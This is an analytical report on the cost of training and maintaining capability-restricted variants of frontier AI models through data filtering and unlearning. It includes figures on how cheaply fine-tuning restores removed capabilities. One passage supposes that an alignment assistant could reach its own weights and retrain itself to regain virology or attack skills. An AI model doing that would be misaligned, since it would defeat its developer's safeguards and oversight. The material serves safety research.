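# The compute and engineering cost of maintaining restricted versions of frontier AI models

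## What a restricted model lineage is and what one frontier model costs to train

A restricted version of an AI model lacks some ability that the developer's main model has. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, have reason to want such versions because the same knowledge can often be used for good or harm. Virology helps people make vaccines but could also help someone make a pathogen, and a person who can find a flaw in a computer system can patch it or exploit it. A developer that could leave such knowledge out of a model while keeping everything else could give that model to more people or let it work with less supervision.

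Suppose a developer wants an assistant for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. The assistant should be expert in machine learning, able to read papers, write training code and run experiments. It should also be weak in virology and cyberattack, so that a stolen or misbehaving copy can do less damage. Because the developer keeps replacing its main model, and an assistant built from an old model falls behind, the developer has to make a new restricted assistant for each generation.

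The *parent model* is the unrestricted model of a given generation. A *restricted variant* is a version of it that lacks one or more chosen capabilities, and a *restricted lineage* is the series of such variants, one for each generation of the parent. The *forget domains* are the subjects the variant should be bad at, here virology and cyberattack, and the *retain domains*, which include machine learning, are those it should stay good at. A *capability profile* lists which capabilities a variant keeps and which it lacks.

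A developer may well want several profiles at once. A vetted vaccine laboratory, for example, might need virology knowledge but have no use for cyberattack knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) numbers the training datasets from 1 to N, where dataset 1 is general "core" text and each of the others teaches a sensitive subject. A profile is any subset of those numbers that includes 1. If virology is dataset 2 and cyberattack is dataset 3, the alignment assistant has the profile {1} and the vaccine laboratory's model has {1, 2}. Each extra subject doubles the number of possible profiles, so two subjects allow four and four subjects allow sixteen. Nobody needs all sixteen, but the number of profiles matters because some methods cost more with each one added, while the cost of others hardly changes.

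### Missing knowledge, refusals and filters

Most restrictions on public models instead rely on training the model to refuse harmful requests and adding classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. Anthropic acknowledges in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that these layers leave the model's knowledge intact. A determined attacker may still find a prompt that gets past them. Someone who steals the weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run it without the classifiers.

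In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. They sort controls by where a developer applies them: to the training data, to the weights during learning, or to the finished system through filters and monitors. System-level controls suppress capabilities by design, and training on examples of refusal or on human preferences mostly suppresses them too. Filtering the training data could remove a capability, and so could unlearning (further training of a finished model to take a capability out), though Siddiqui and colleagues point to growing evidence that unlearned material leaves traces and can come back.

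Testers can check whether a capability is missing or still present by trying to bring it back. Roland and colleagues fine-tune each model on 512 sequences from the forget domain, about half a million tokens (word fragments), and then measure its performance in that domain again. If this small amount of training restores the skill, the model still had it. They describe the test as a model of a limited adversary, and expect that with much more data or compute, even a model that never saw the material would gain some of the skill. Whether a capability is missing is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how close the training needed to restore it comes to the training needed to teach it from scratch.

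The expense comes from variants that truly lack a capability, because they need different weights, or at least weights with a removable part. Refusals and classifiers sit on top of one set of weights, which the developer has already paid for. The obvious approach is to train a separate model for each profile, which both Roland and colleagues and Anthropic call prohibitive at frontier scale. Whether they are right depends on what one run costs and how many runs a lineage needs.

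### How much computation training takes

A model goes through three main phases of training. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text and acquires most of its factual knowledge. *Midtraining* is a shorter phase on selected, high-quality data. *Post-training* turns the model into an assistant or an agent, partly by training it to imitate good answers and increasingly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

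The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. For a dense model, in which every parameter (weight) takes part in processing every token, there is a good rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the sum of 2 FLOP per parameter per token for the forward pass and about 4 for the backward pass. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction by multiplying each parameter by one number and adding the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model, takes about twice as much computation because it calculates both how the error depends on each layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to adjust earlier layers. The rule leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another over long texts. Many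 frontier models are also "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so for those models the rule should count only the active parameters.

*Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a model of 3.848 billion parameters trained on 65.3 billion tokens. Under the rule, training compute was six times the product of those numbers, or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The job took 43 hours on eight Nvidia B200 chips, or 344 chip-hours, at about $2.90 per chip-hour, so 10^21 FLOP cost roughly $660.

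The main experiments of Roland and colleagues are smaller still. Their 800-million-parameter model was trained on about 16 billion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10^19 FLOP and costs about $50 at Vergnes's rate. Training five separately filtered versions would cost $250 instead, a negligible difference for a research group. Five versions of a frontier model would also cost five times as much as one, but the cost of one is millions of times larger.

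Larger budgets call for a more careful conversion from FLOP to dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this one:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a job achieves. For pretraining on the H800 chips that Chinese developers use, Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35%. For reinforcement learning they assume only 5 to 20%, and 1 to 10% in their appendix, because the model spends much of that phase generating text, which uses less of the chips' capacity than training does. At $2 per chip-hour, running 10^26 FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second costs about $190 million at 30% utilisation and about $560 million at 10%.

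### The price of one frontier run

The best-documented large training run is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the training took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $490 million. It calculated the cost once by multiplying the chip-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour, and again by spreading the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and adding the electricity. Both methods gave $490 million, which supports the price assumptions. The agreement is weaker evidence for the number of chip-hours, because both methods use the same count, which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's often vague public statements.

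In a summary of its findings, Epoch AI puts the same run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and calls it the largest known. The two estimates are slightly hard to reconcile, because dividing one by the other implies that the chips ran at 57% of their peak 16-bit speed. That is far above what Denain and Wu assume for H800s, which have slower memory and connections. xAI may have done part of the work in a faster, lower-precision format, or one of the figures may be off. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost $1.1 billion. Scaling up Vergnes's hobby project by a factor of 330,000 gives $330 million. Half a billion dollars is a fair central figure, though the true cost could be half or twice that.

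It is also a figure for 2025. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and most developers no longer publish how much they use. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database rose roughly tenfold from GPT-4 in 2023 to July 2026, reaching hundreds of millions of dollars. The database would not include a larger run that nobody disclosed. At Grok 4's price per operation, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1 billion, close to the 2024 forecast by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

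A second full-sized training run would be a large expense for a frontier developer, but it would not double the company's costs. Denain and Wu find that final training runs took only about 10 to 23% of research compute spending at three companies. Total spending is also large: Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

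### The growing share of reinforcement learning

Until recently, "the training run" mostly meant pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining, and describes a massive shift since then towards reinforcement learning applied to an existing model. GPT-5 is an example. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that it would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern of earlier GPT releases, but OpenAI departed from that pattern.

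In June 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pretraining. A month later xAI said that it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, which Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* singled out as the standout figure of the launch. A slide from the launch seemed to show about equal compute for the two phases. By 2026 reinforcement learning had overtaken pretraining in at least one case. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, relays a disclosure by the coding company Cursor that its Composer 1.5 model took more compute in reinforcement learning than in the pretraining of its base. Composer is a specialised product, and one such case does not establish a ratio for general frontier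 models. Epoch AI has also cautioned that there is little data on the scaling of reinforcement learning. Still, reinforcement learning's share of compute is clearly rising, and half of the total is a defensible guess for a recent frontier model.

A developer that pretrains a second model on filtered data has paid for only part of a finished restricted variant. It must also pay for reinforcement learning, which runs at lower utilisation and so costs more per operation. But it may not have to repeat pretraining for every release. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from post-training alone. Under that pattern, a single filtered base could serve several generations of restricted variants.

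### The cost ledger

Six items cover what a restricted variant costs. Each counts only what the developer spends beyond the cost of making the parent model.

| Item | What the developer pays for | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Defining the forget domains and finding the training documents that teach them | Definitions and first classifier once; new data every generation |
| Producing the weights | A second pretraining run, or unlearning, or another method | Every generation that has a new base model; with some methods, for every variant |
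| Post-training | Turning the restricted base into a working assistant | Every variant, every generation |
| Testing | Checking that the forget domains are gone, that they stay gone under fine-tuning, and that the retain domains are intact | Every variant, every generation, and again after major updates |
| Serving | Chips and memory to run another set of weights | Continuously, while the variant is in use |
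| Staff time | Building the pipeline, then running and repairing it | Mostly once; the rest every generation |

Written as a sum, the cost of a lineage is:

setup + for each generation [labelling + for each variant (weights + post-training + testing + serving + staff time)]

Labelling is outside the inner bracket because one pass over the data can mark every sensitive subject, however many variants are made later. Much of the engineering described in later sections moves other items out of the inner bracket too. GRAM, the method of Roland and colleagues, does this for the weights by producing several profiles from one training run.

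These costs also depend on each other. Siddiqui and colleagues stress that data filtering works only if it catches almost every document that teaches the unwanted skill, and that if the skill survives, the model must be retrained on a corrected dataset. A cheap classifier that misses too much can therefore lead to a failed test and a second training run, which costs far more than the filtering. Staff time is also easy to underestimate. In the 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues, research staff made up 29 to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model. A variant that reuses the parent's code and recipes should need much less than that, but it can still take specialists away from work on the next parent model for months.

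### Compute ratio: what a loss of quality costs

The variant may come out slightly worse than its parent at the things it should still do well. Comparing this loss with the other costs requires expressing it as lost compute, which Roland and colleagues do with a measure called the *compute ratio*.

It starts from the loss, the average error in predicting the next token of text that the model has not seen (lower is better). The developer trains a baseline model on all the data and records its loss on each subject as training goes on, about a hundred times in the experiments of Roland and colleagues. A smooth curve L fitted to those points gives the baseline's loss at any step. Read backwards, as L⁻¹, it gives the step at which the baseline had reached any particular loss. For a model M with loss ℓ(M) on some subject, and a baseline B with final loss ℓ(B),

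compute ratio = L⁻¹(ℓ(M)) ÷ L⁻¹(ℓ(B))

A ratio of 0.8 means M is as good on that subject as the baseline was after 80% of its training. The fitted curve is a power law, L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of steps and A, s₀ and α are constants that differ by subject. The curve falls toward zero as s increases, so a variant that beats the baseline gets a ratio above 1.

Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps and ends with a loss of 2.00 on machine-learning text, with α = 0.05 and s₀ = 0. The restricted variant ends at 2.02, which is 1% worse. The ratio is (2.00 ÷ 2.02)^(1/0.05), or 0.990^20, which is 0.82, so the baseline reached a loss of 2.02 at about step 82,000. On a $490 million run, that 1% gap represents about $88 million of compute. A loss 5% worse would lower the ratio to 0.38. These constants are illustrative, and with a steeper curve the same gap represents less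 compute. At α = 0.1, the 1% gap is equivalent to about a tenth of the compute.

The developer wants a ratio of 1 or more in a retain domain and, ideally, 0 in a forget domain. No model reaches 0, because general skill with language carries over to every subject. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and left chosen topics out of the data. A model that had never seen stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them, since most of the words in such a story have nothing to do with deadlines. A forget-domain ratio is therefore best compared with that of a model that never saw the subject, and 0.65 does not mean that two thirds of a dangerous skill is left.

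Benchmark scores, the usual way to compare models, are poor at detecting reductions of this size. Two models that each get about 90% on a test of 500 questions can differ by three points through chance alone, and a variant that had lost a fifth of its effective training could easily fall inside that margin. Differences are even harder to detect when both models score near the top of the scale. Loss is averaged over millions of tokens and can reveal a gap of 1%. But it measures prediction, and Roland and colleagues grant that it may not fully capture what a model can do or what happens to a restriction once post-training begins.

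Two models of equal quality can also take very different amounts of compute to train if their recipes differ. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the coding company Magic reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model with public weights, using about one fiftieth of the FLOP. The advantage was about 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on worked mathematics problems. A developer's recipe improves between generations, so the baseline in a compute ratio has to match the variant in recipe as well as size. A restricted variant built with this year's methods could match last year's parent on every test and still be far behind an unrestricted model built this year for the same money.

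## Filtering the training data and pretraining a second model

The most direct way to keep a model from learning a capability is to remove the relevant text from its training data. Estimates of the computation this takes range from almost nothing to prohibitive, mainly because people use "filtering" to mean two different things. Finding and removing the documents adds about 1% or less to the computation of a large training run, while pretraining another model on the remaining documents takes about as much computation as pretraining the parent did.

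If a developer is content for none of its models to know much virology, it can filter the data before its only pretraining run, and the restriction costs little more than the filter. The cost is larger if the developer also wants an unrestricted model, because the two models need different data and, with this method, separate pretraining runs.

### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of such a filter. The researchers pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the data, and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. WMDP-Bio comes with 24,453 scientific papers containing the kind of knowledge it tests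 and 66,360 papers on general biology, which gave the researchers labelled examples for building a filter.

The filter starts with a keyword search. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to extract technical terms that would rarely appear in ordinary text from 15,231 of the sensitive papers. In a second pass, they used it to check that each term, on its own, had some bearing on biological risk. They then dropped terms that were just as common in general biology, which left a blocklist of 6,178. A simple program searched about 410 million pretraining documents and 89 million midtraining documents for these terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set.

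The other 8.4% went to a classifier, a version of ModernBERT-Large that the researchers had fine-tuned. It has about 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it on 198,184 documents of varied kinds, because a classifier that has seen only scientific papers may miss the same knowledge in a lecture or a news article. A smaller Llama model rewrote papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama labelled about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had caught. The classifier processes long documents in chunks and rejects the whole document if it flags any chunk.

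The amount of text removed depends on the classifier's threshold. At the setting O'Brien and colleagues mainly used, the classifier rejected about 5% of midtraining documents. At a more lenient setting, it rejected 2% of midtraining documents and less than 1% of pretraining documents. Using the blocklist alone, and discarding every document with at least two blocked terms, removes 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. On labelled test sets, the blocklist caught 98% of the sensitive documents, but only 44 to 58% of the documents it flagged were sensitive. False alarms must make up a far larger share of flagged documents on the open web, where sensitive documents are much rarer.

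### What the filter costs

O'Brien and colleagues counted the computation for their most expensive configuration, in which the classifier checks both the pretraining and the midtraining data.

| Job | FLOP | Share of filtering total | Needed again for new data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling web pages with Llama 3.3 70B | 4.45 × 10^19 | 17% | No |
| Generating synthetic text with Llama 3.3 70B | 1.33 × 10^20 | 51% | No |
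| Training the ModernBERT classifier | 6.08 × 10^18 | 2% | No |
| Running the classifier on pretraining data | 6.92 × 10^19 | 26% | Yes |
| Running the classifier on midtraining data | 7.77 × 10^18 | 3% | Yes |
| Total | 2.62 × 10^20 | | |

Training one model took 3.14 × 10^22 FLOP, and filtering added 0.83% to that. About 70% of the filtering compute went into building the filter, which a developer can reuse for other models. Scanning the training data added the other 0.25% or so.

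The training figure is higher than the rule of six would give because the team saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed, which brought the measured compute to 8.32 FLOP per parameter per token. With six, training would take 2.26 × 10^22 FLOP, and the filter's share would rise only slightly, to 1.2%.

The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, and training one model took about 15,600 chip-hours. Filtering therefore used 18% as much hardware time as training, about 22 times its share when measured in FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, filtering cost about $5,800 and training about $31,000.

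The training runs reached 56% of the chips' peak speed, while the filtering run averaged under 3%, or under 1% if the day and a half covers only the scan. Several things could explain the gap. The FLOP count excludes the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors. If the search ran on the same machines as the classifier, the H100s would have sat idle while it worked through half a billion documents. It is also hard to keep an H100 busy with a 400-million-parameter classifier, because loading text and splitting it into chunks can take longer than the arithmetic. And a team has little reason to optimise a job that it runs once, on chips donated by a cloud company, when most of the money goes to training.

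Most of that waste looks avoidable. A developer could run the keyword search in advance on cheap machines and send only the escalated documents to the accelerators. Still, anyone budgeting for a filter should use chip-hours, because developers pay for those, and a filter reported as adding "less than 1%" in FLOP can add many times that percentage in chip-hours.

Expert labels may cost more than the computation needed to build a filter. O'Brien and colleagues report that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, though they could download them rather than make their own. The computation to build their filter would have cost about $120 at the price Vergnes paid per operation. A developer that wants to remove a subject nobody has labelled has to pay specialists to decide what belongs in it, and its lawyers and security staff will probably want to be involved in that decision.

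### Why the overhead shrinks as models grow

The computation for the scan follows from the rule of six, except that a classifier only makes predictions and so needs just the 2 FLOP of the forward pass. Let C be the number of parameters in the classifier, P the number of active parameters in the model, D the number of training tokens and s the share of those tokens that the classifier has to read. Then

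overhead ≈ (2 × C × s × D) ÷ (6 × P × D) = (C × s) ÷ (3 × P)

D cancels, so training for longer doesn't change the percentage. The percentage depends on the classifier's size relative to the model's and on how much of the text the blocklist passes without sending it to the classifier.

For Deep Ignorance, C is 0.4 billion and P is 6.9 billion. With s at 8.4%, the formula gives 0.16% for the pretraining scan. The FLOP count in the table implies about twice that, which corresponds to an s of about 17%. The most likely reason for the difference is that 8.4% is the share of documents escalated, not of tokens. Longer documents are more likely to contain two blocked terms, so the escalated documents contain more than 8.4% of the tokens.

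With the same filter and a model with 100 billion active parameters, the overhead falls to 0.023%. If a pretraining run at Grok 4's scale costs about $245 million (half the estimated $490 million), the scan costs about $55,000. The Deep Ignorance scan may have used chips so inefficiently that its share of chip time was about 75 times its share of the FLOP. Even at that ratio, the scan would cost about $4 million, less than 2% of the cost of the run.

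A developer could spend some of the saving on a better classifier. One with 7 billion parameters, reading the same 17% of the text, would add 0.4%, or about $1 million. The overhead becomes large as the classifier approaches the size of the model, reaching one third when C equals P and there is no blocklist. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic got their most accurate results from a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the company's main models at the time. They judged it too expensive to run over the whole corpus and used a much smaller fine-tuned model instead.

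Filtering also leaves less data to train on. To match the baseline's token count, the Deep Ignorance models made slightly more than one pass through the filtered text, and Chen and colleagues drew replacement documents from a larger pool. Both are easy when text is plentiful. Losing data matters more in midtraining, where a developer selects a small amount of excellent material and may have nothing equally good to replace what the filter removes.

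### The price of the second run

Pretraining again costs far more than any of these sums. A second run at Grok 4's scale costs about $245 million, and one for a parent model trained with 10^27 FLOP in total, half of it in pretraining, would cost about $500 million. That covers one base model with one capability profile, before any post-training, and the vaccine laboratory's model needs another run. The cost of a full second run is the baseline for judging unlearning, distillation and methods that produce several variants from one run, all of which are meant to produce a similar model for less money.

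Repeating the pretraining half of each final run would raise a developer's research compute by perhaps 5 to 12%, based on Denain and Wu's figures. The second run also needs a large cluster for weeks or months. If the company is short of chips, the resulting delay to its next parent model may matter more than the extra compute.

The developer also needs trial runs to find out whether the filter works. Chen and colleagues tested two classifiers on documents that language models had written, using the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of targets caught. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96, and a small fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. When the researchers pretrained models on the filtered data, filtering with the small classifier alone reduced the models' knowledge about weapons, but filtering with both unexpectedly increased it slightly. They suspect that real web documents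 differ too much from the synthetic test documents.

A filter that performs well on labelled examples can still fail once a model has trained on its output, and only pretraining reveals the failure. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a $476,000 compute contract and used much of that compute to compare filters. At $2 per chip-hour, the contract would cover about fifteen of their runs. For a frontier developer, a trial at 1% of the parent model's pretraining compute costs about $2.5 million. Five such trials would cost more than even a very wasteful scan of the training data, but far less than discovering the problem after a full run.

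### What filtering removes, and what it damages

O'Brien and colleagues tried four combinations of filters. They tested for the knowledge they wanted to remove in two ways, because a model can score well on multiple-choice tests without that knowledge. Always picking the longest answer, for example, scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. For the multiple-choice version, they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the "cloze" version, they put each option after the question separately and check which one the model finds most probable. Guessing scores 25% on both versions. The general average combines MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, with three tests of common sense and reading.

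| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
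| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Every filtered model scores close to chance on the cloze questions, but on multiple choice they keep roughly half or more of the baseline's margin over chance. Some of that margin may come from skill at taking tests, and some probably comes from biology the models learned from permitted text.

The side effects are small. Using the blocklist alone throughout training lowers the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and adding the classifier in midtraining reduces that loss to 0.1. The higher general averages among filtered models come mostly from LAMBADA, a reading test on which one filtered model beats the baseline by 7 points. That gap is probably luck, since the paper gives the baseline's LAMBADA score as 47% in one place and 52% in another. In its blog post about the project, *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI says it was surprised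 that discarding around a tenth of the data did so little harm, and concludes that filtering too little is a more common worry than filtering too much.

These models were weak, however. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the baseline passed 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test, and did not turn any of them into assistants. A frontier model learns more from each passing mention of a subject, and people will ask it to do much harder tasks than answering exam questions.

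Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect at Anthropic. They filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin above chance. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to remove, and the researchers chose a threshold that caused no significant drop in any harmless ability they tested. When they filtered more aggressively, chemistry and biology declined most. Prose, code and general knowledge stayed steady at every threshold, while the mathematics results were too noisy to interpret. These results are encouraging for an alignment assistant, which can do its job with less knowledge of chemistry.

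### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page even when only one paragraph is sensitive. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) label individual tokens instead. With loss masking, the model can still read the sensitive tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces those tokens so that the model never sees them. Both methods keep the rest of the document in use.

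The experiments used medicine as the domain to forget and biology as a neighbouring domain to retain, with models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In a series of 521-million-parameter models with 3 to 50% of their training tokens removed, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering did for the same damage to medicine. The gap widened with model size. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

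Those figures correspond to compute ratios of about 0.00014 and 0.03, though Rathi and Radford compare against baseline models of different sizes and Roland and colleagues against earlier stages of a single run. The 7,000 figure also looks less reliable than the 30. The models in the experiment span about two orders of magnitude in compute, and 7,000 is nearly four, so the estimate must extrapolate the baseline's curve well below the smallest model trained. But other tests also suggest a large effect. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and with token filtering their answers to everyday health questions were correct a tenth as often, with no noticeable loss on the retain subjects.

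If the trend with size continues, frontier developers would get a stronger restriction than any of these experiments shows, for a smaller share of their budget. Rathi and Radford say that running their classifiers takes a small fraction of pretraining compute. A token filter has to read everything, so s is 1 in the overhead formula, but for a 400-million-parameter classifier and a model with 100 billion active parameters, the overhead is still only 0.13%, or about $330,000 on a $245 million run. There is also a small hidden expense because masked or replaced tokens still take up places in the training batch. A developer that hides 5% of its tokens pays to process them, though the model learns little from them.

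Token filtering makes the second run more useful but does not reduce the compute it requires. The developer still has to pretrain from scratch, because filtering the data afterwards does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The developer also needs labels for individual words. Rathi and Radford get theirs from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and then train classifiers that use little compute to reproduce those labels.

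### How cheaply fine-tuning undoes it

Filtering resists tampering better than any restriction added after training, but undoing it is still cheap. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the sensitive papers. The models improved, but EleutherAI reports that they remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered baseline. They were more than ten times as resistant as the best post-training defences the team tested. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that such an attack takes about 10 hours on one H200 chip and costs about $50.

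Their own experiments used protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences and can help predict the effects of mutations. They pretrained models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering hurt the larger models more, because scaling up a filtered model improved its predictions of mutation effects in viral proteins only about a third as much as scaling up an unfiltered one. The gains on other proteins were the same. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral families they had left out. For the 3-billion-parameter model, full recovery at predicting viral sequences took 12 to 20 hours on an H100, which cost $47 to $79. By the rule of six, this fine-tuning used at most 0.4% of the model's pretraining compute.

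Undoing the filtering costs more for larger models. If the cost stayed near 0.4% of the training run's cost at frontier scale, undoing a $245 million filtered run would cost about $1 million. Nobody has tested this, and the 0.4% figure comes from a protein model, which is a poor guide to a general assistant.

Whether $50 is a realistic cost for an attacker depends on the fine-tuning data they can get. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may be the main obstacle, because assembling a dangerous collection takes expertise that most attackers lack. The protein study shows what happens without that obstacle, since viral sequences are in public databases. Much of the good material on cyberattacks is public too. If a restricted variant's weights stay on the developer's servers, an attacker must also steal them first. But an alignment assistant runs training jobs as part of its work. If it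 can reach a copy of its own weights and download the right papers, it could do the fine-tuning itself, so the developer has to guard against that separately.

Filtered models can still use sensitive information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of sensitive papers. A filtered model did little better than chance on these questions alone, but it scored close to the unfiltered baseline when the prompt included the abstract. If an assistant can search the scientific literature, developers would need to restrict its search results as well as its training data.

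The same weakness could save the developer money. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge. The vaccine laboratory might then use the same filtered model as the alignment assistant, plus a virology library, and the developer would avoid a $245 million pretraining run. The laboratory would probably notice the difference from an unfiltered model, because planning a research programme is much harder than answering a question about an abstract, but the filtered model with the library may be good enough for many purposes.

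### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the trouble with cyberattack

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a frontier-scale model that it had made worse at hacking because it was about to publish the weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement learning environments but kept general coding.

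Moonshot AI did not repeat pretraining for Kimi K3.1 Pro and kept the 2.8 trillion parameters of its predecessor, Kimi K3, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3 with much more post-training compute. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the cuts applied to midtraining and reinforcement learning. The new model presumably retained whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining.

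Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as post-training grew. According to Maier's summary, the causes were security content in the general midtraining data and security tasks among the reinforcement learning problems. To measure the effect of removing both, Moonshot used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing.

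Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version without the cuts solved 90.5%. The earlier K3 solved 33.3%, and V4.1-Flash, an open model from the rival company DeepSeek, solved 85.7%. Removing the security data thus doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and put the model behind an open competitor. That fits Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the limits of what open models can do. The filtering fails as a restriction, however, because the released model can still exploit about four out of five real flaws. The cuts reversed only a sixth of the 57-point gain in hacking ability between K3 and the uncut version.

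This may be partly because Moonshot filtered only the later stages. A full second run on filtered data might do better, but nobody has published one for cyberattack at this scale. Even then, cyberattack skills would still overlap with ordinary programming. An engineer tracking down a memory error in training code and an attacker looking for one in the Linux kernel both read unfamiliar code, guess where it breaks, and test the guess. Reinforcement learning on general coding tasks strengthens all of these skills, and removing documents can't eliminate one use while preserving the other.

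Filtering suits virology better than hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best on precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, and less well on broad tendencies such as producing toxic text. Facts about viruses fit that description. Hacking depends partly on knowledge, such as how a known class of attack works, and partly on general programming skill. Filtering can remove some of the knowledge, but a model that is good enough at programming can work much of it out again.

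This is a problem for the alignment assistant, which has to be an excellent programmer. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Filtering its training data evidently left plenty of coding ability, but without a score for an unfiltered version, we can't tell how much was lost. A harsher filter would start to remove material on debugging, operating systems and networking, and the assistant would get worse at running experiments long before it became harmless. Token-level filtering could keep the useful parts of mixed documents, but it wouldn't remove attack skills the model learns from permitted code. A developer should probably expect a filtered assistant to be weak in virology but only somewhat weaker at cyberattacks, and keep it in a secure environment for that reason.

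Chen and colleagues suggest extending their method to alignment papers that describe how an AI system might deceive its makers or cheat on its training objective, hoping that models not trained on them will be less able and less inclined to do so. Those papers are central to the assistant's retain domain. A developer that removed them from its main model's training data would have to keep them in the assistant's, so it could no longer use the main model as the assistant's base, even if virology and cyberattack knowledge were easy to remove afterwards.

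## Removing capabilities after training by unlearning

Unlearning avoids a second pretraining run by briefly training the finished parent model further. This cuts the compute cost from hundreds of millions of dollars to thousands, but with most methods, equally brief fine-tuning restores the capability. A few methods published in 2026 are much harder to reverse, at least on small models.

### Three methods and their loss functions

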